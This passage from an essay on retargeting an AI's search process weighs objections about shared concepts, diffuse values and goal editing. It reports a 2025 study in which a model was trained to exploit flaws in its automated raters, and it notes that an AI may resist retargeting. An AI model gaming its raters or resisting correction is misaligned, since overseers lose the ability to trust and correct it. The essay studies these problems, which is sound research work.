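The sharp left turn also makes it hard to choose when to retarget an AI. Early in training, the AI may not yet have the concept researchers want to use, so they would have to keep it contained until it did. If they retarget it before the turn, the new goal has to survive the rapid change that Soares expects to break alignment. If they wait until after the turn, the AI may be capable enough to resist.

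An AI's goal may also be harder to find in its network than its concept of a tree. Researchers can find the tree concept by showing the network pictures of trees and watching which parts respond, but no picture reliably makes an AI intend something.

### Whether AIs will share the relevant concepts

In June 2024 Wentworth compared his views with Yudkowsky's and traced most of the difference to natural abstraction. His best guess was that Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to think in concepts alien to people, at least where it matters for safety. Wentworth wrote that if he believed this too, he would find a 99% chance of disaster reasonable.

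Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected its concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern possible actions, and most of all when they involve facts about the AI's own workings. The two largely agree about physics, so his reply narrowed the disagreement to concepts such as helpfulness or corrigibility, which researchers might want to write into the search.

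The mathematics of natural latents does little to settle this objection, because it has worked most clearly for things like gases and rigid objects, whereas values are partly facts about the minds that hold them.

Simon Skade, who did alignment research until August 2025, made this point in the comments on *The Plan*'s 2025 update. Skade accepts that natural abstractions exist but makes an exception for concepts, such as love and humor, that depend on how a particular kind of mind is built.

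Everyday words offer more examples. "Behind" implies a viewer in some position, "salient" implies a mind with limited attention, and "contaminate" implies someone who wants a thing kept clean. People also separate textures from edges in a way that some image-recognition networks do not. Some of these examples cause more trouble than others. Any robot with a camera has a use for "behind", but an AI might have no preference of its own that corresponds to "contaminate".

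An AI trained on human writing will presumably learn to predict how people use all these words. Skade's second objection would still apply, because it concerns how values change. People revise what they care about as they learn and reflect, and Skade thinks how they do this depends on human mental architecture. If an AI with a different architecture received a copy of someone's present values, it might revise them in ways that person would reject.

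Skade concludes that developers would need an indirect target, such as coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But an AI is unlikely to form that concept unless someone teaches it, and Skade finds it hard to imagine how anyone would then point the search at the concept.

Even an indirect target can become ambiguous as an AI learns. Suppose an AI has a simple model of its overseer's mind, with one component labeled "values", and aims to satisfy whatever that component contains. Later it learns much more psychology. Its new model includes urges, desires that the person endorses on reflection, and the person's own opinions about what they want, but nothing that clearly matches the old component. This is an ontological crisis, as described earlier, and the AI would have to choose among several possible replacements for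 its original concept.

The alternative Skade mentions is to build an AI that shares the relevant parts of human architecture. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is pursuing this. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes first sketching how innate drives such as compassion and norm-following might work in people, then spending 2025 applying that knowledge to the technical alignment problem.

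Another reader answered that a shared architecture solves only half the problem. It makes an AI more likely to have human concepts of value, but it does not make researchers any better at aiming the AI at those concepts, which the reader thought was necessary for a good outcome. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises a related concern that even if an AI has concepts for what people care about, they may be very fuzzy. A search that optimizes hard for a fuzzy concept could select extreme cases that people would never have counted as examples of it.

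### Whether there is one place to edit

A different critic of the 2025 update doubts the third step of retargeting. The critic thinks a mind has no single place that holds its ultimate goal. Its values are spread through its habits, drives, principles, ways of settling inner conflicts and understanding of what things are for. Changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind with the right values. The critic expects the first AGI to be similar, without even a clean division between what it values and what it understands.

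The reply to this objection starts from people's ability to plan as if they had quite different goals, with results not much worse than their real plans. A pacifist can think like a general while playing a war game. Over short periods, the ability to plan seems largely independent of the planner's goals. If an edit could start this kind of hypothetical reasoning in a mind and keep it running indefinitely, the result would already be a powerful search aimed at a target someone else had chosen.

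The same reader also argued that capable minds solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, and that they move quickly between subproblems that may have little in common. If they use the same general machinery for every subproblem, something inside them must be able to redirect that machinery easily and precisely, and researchers might learn to use the same controls.

The critic partly accepted this. With perhaps a century of research in philosophy and neuroscience, people might learn to edit someone so that they work on a chosen mathematical problem for ten minutes. Redirecting someone permanently seemed much harder to the critic, who gave the example of a smart person about to spend 50 years alone on an island with plenty of supplies. The critic asked whether one fairly simple edit at the start could make that person spend a significant part of those years on a particular open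 problem in algebraic number theory.

Sooner or later the person will ask, "Why am I working on this?" Mathematicians need the tendency to ask this to make progress, because they constantly have to judge whether a special case or a neighboring problem is worth their time. It is hard to see how an editor could stop a person from questioning the main project without also damaging their ability to choose smaller ones.

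The editor could instead give the person a good answer to the question, and the critic considered several:

- False memories might convince the person that hidden overseers will take them home once they solve the problem. For the story to hold up, it would usually have to describe a system of checking and reward that could really exist. The editor might then just as well build that system and leave the memories alone.
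- The editor might make the person fascinated by the problem. A small nudge could work on someone who already knows the subject and nearly cares about it. For an unfamiliar problem, the editor would first have to find out which other questions it connects to, and finding that out could be a large part of solving it.
- A religion that makes the problem sacred would run into both of these difficulties.

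After several hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic. The critic now thought long-term retargeting might be possible for a well-defined research problem, if the editor could accept roughly a tenth of the person's full effort. Repeated edits over the 50 years also looked more promising than a single edit.

Human values are a harder target than a theorem, because the edit would have to keep working however much the AI later changed. The critic therefore considered a more limited job, in which an AI works out how to copy human minds into computers and the copies then help stop further AGI development. But an AI that could do more than 100 years of such research in a month would do over three years of it each day. If it applied the same ability to AI research, it might take only days to leave the range in which the edit was safe.

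The island is an imperfect guide to AI because nobody designed people to take on new goals, whereas developers train language models to pursue whatever task a user sets. A model that writes code for one user and plans a wedding for the next seems much easier to redirect than the mathematician. However, switching tasks like this is closer to the ten-minute case than to the 50-year one, because the user's request sets only the immediate task. The model's training determines which requests it accepts, how it carries them out and what it does when its instructions don't cover a situation. Retargeting is meant to change these more lasting tendencies.

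### Finding and editing goals in trained models

In 2025 researchers made some progress on finding goals in language models. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the automated systems that rate answers during training, including exploiting those systems' flaws. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

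The experiment shows that a hidden objective can be found, but retargeting requires finding a concept and a search process separately, which the teams did not have to do. They could also use the training data, which would reveal less about a goal that developed without anyone planting it.

The evidence on editing is similar. Also in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in the internal activity of two small open models that corresponded to traits such as sycophancy. They could strengthen a trait by adding its direction to the model's activity or weaken it by subtracting the direction, but subtracting it while the model was in use also tended to make the model less capable.

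These results are some evidence against the view that everything resembling a value is hopelessly scattered, because a single direction affected a broad pattern of behavior. But flattery is a style of response, and a model can tend to flatter without planning toward any outcome. The loss of capability also suggests that the direction had other functions, as the critic of simple edits would predict. A better test would be to give a model a new long-term goal through an internal edit, then check whether it still pursued that goal competently after weeks of work and further training.

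### What success or failure would mean for Wentworth's claims

If capable AIs share the relevant human concepts and have a search process that accepts new goals, a theory of abstraction would remove much of the aiming problem. Wentworth's priorities would then look right, even though he says little about decision theory in his later plans.

Retargeting would even eliminate some decision puzzles. The twin prisoner's dilemma arises because each copy cares about its own payoff. If researchers gave both copies the same impersonal goal, such as keeping a particular forest healthy, neither would gain anything by defecting.

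But the edit would replace only the goal. The search process would keep its old method of predicting what would happen if it acted differently, and it would still need a way to bargain with AIs that had other goals. If its old method were poor, the AI might give in to threats or enter a commitment race on behalf of the forest. Successfully replacing the goal would therefore support the claim that these problems are unimportant only if the AI already chose well enough, or if its new goal led it to correct the way it chose.

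If concepts are shared but values are diffuse, researchers could locate the right concept and still have no single place in the AI to insert it as a goal. The prerequisite claim might still hold, because people who tried to train or build values into an AI from the start would want to say what those values refer to. But there would no longer be reason to hope that alignment would soon follow a theory of abstraction, since researchers would still have to work out how minds come to have values.

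If Yudkowsky and Skade are right about the concepts themselves, a theory of natural abstraction could be correct about gases and trees and still not help aim an AI at human values. Developers would have to choose targets they can describe in physical terms or find a way to give an AI human concepts that it would not form by itself, and a better decision theory would not help with either task.
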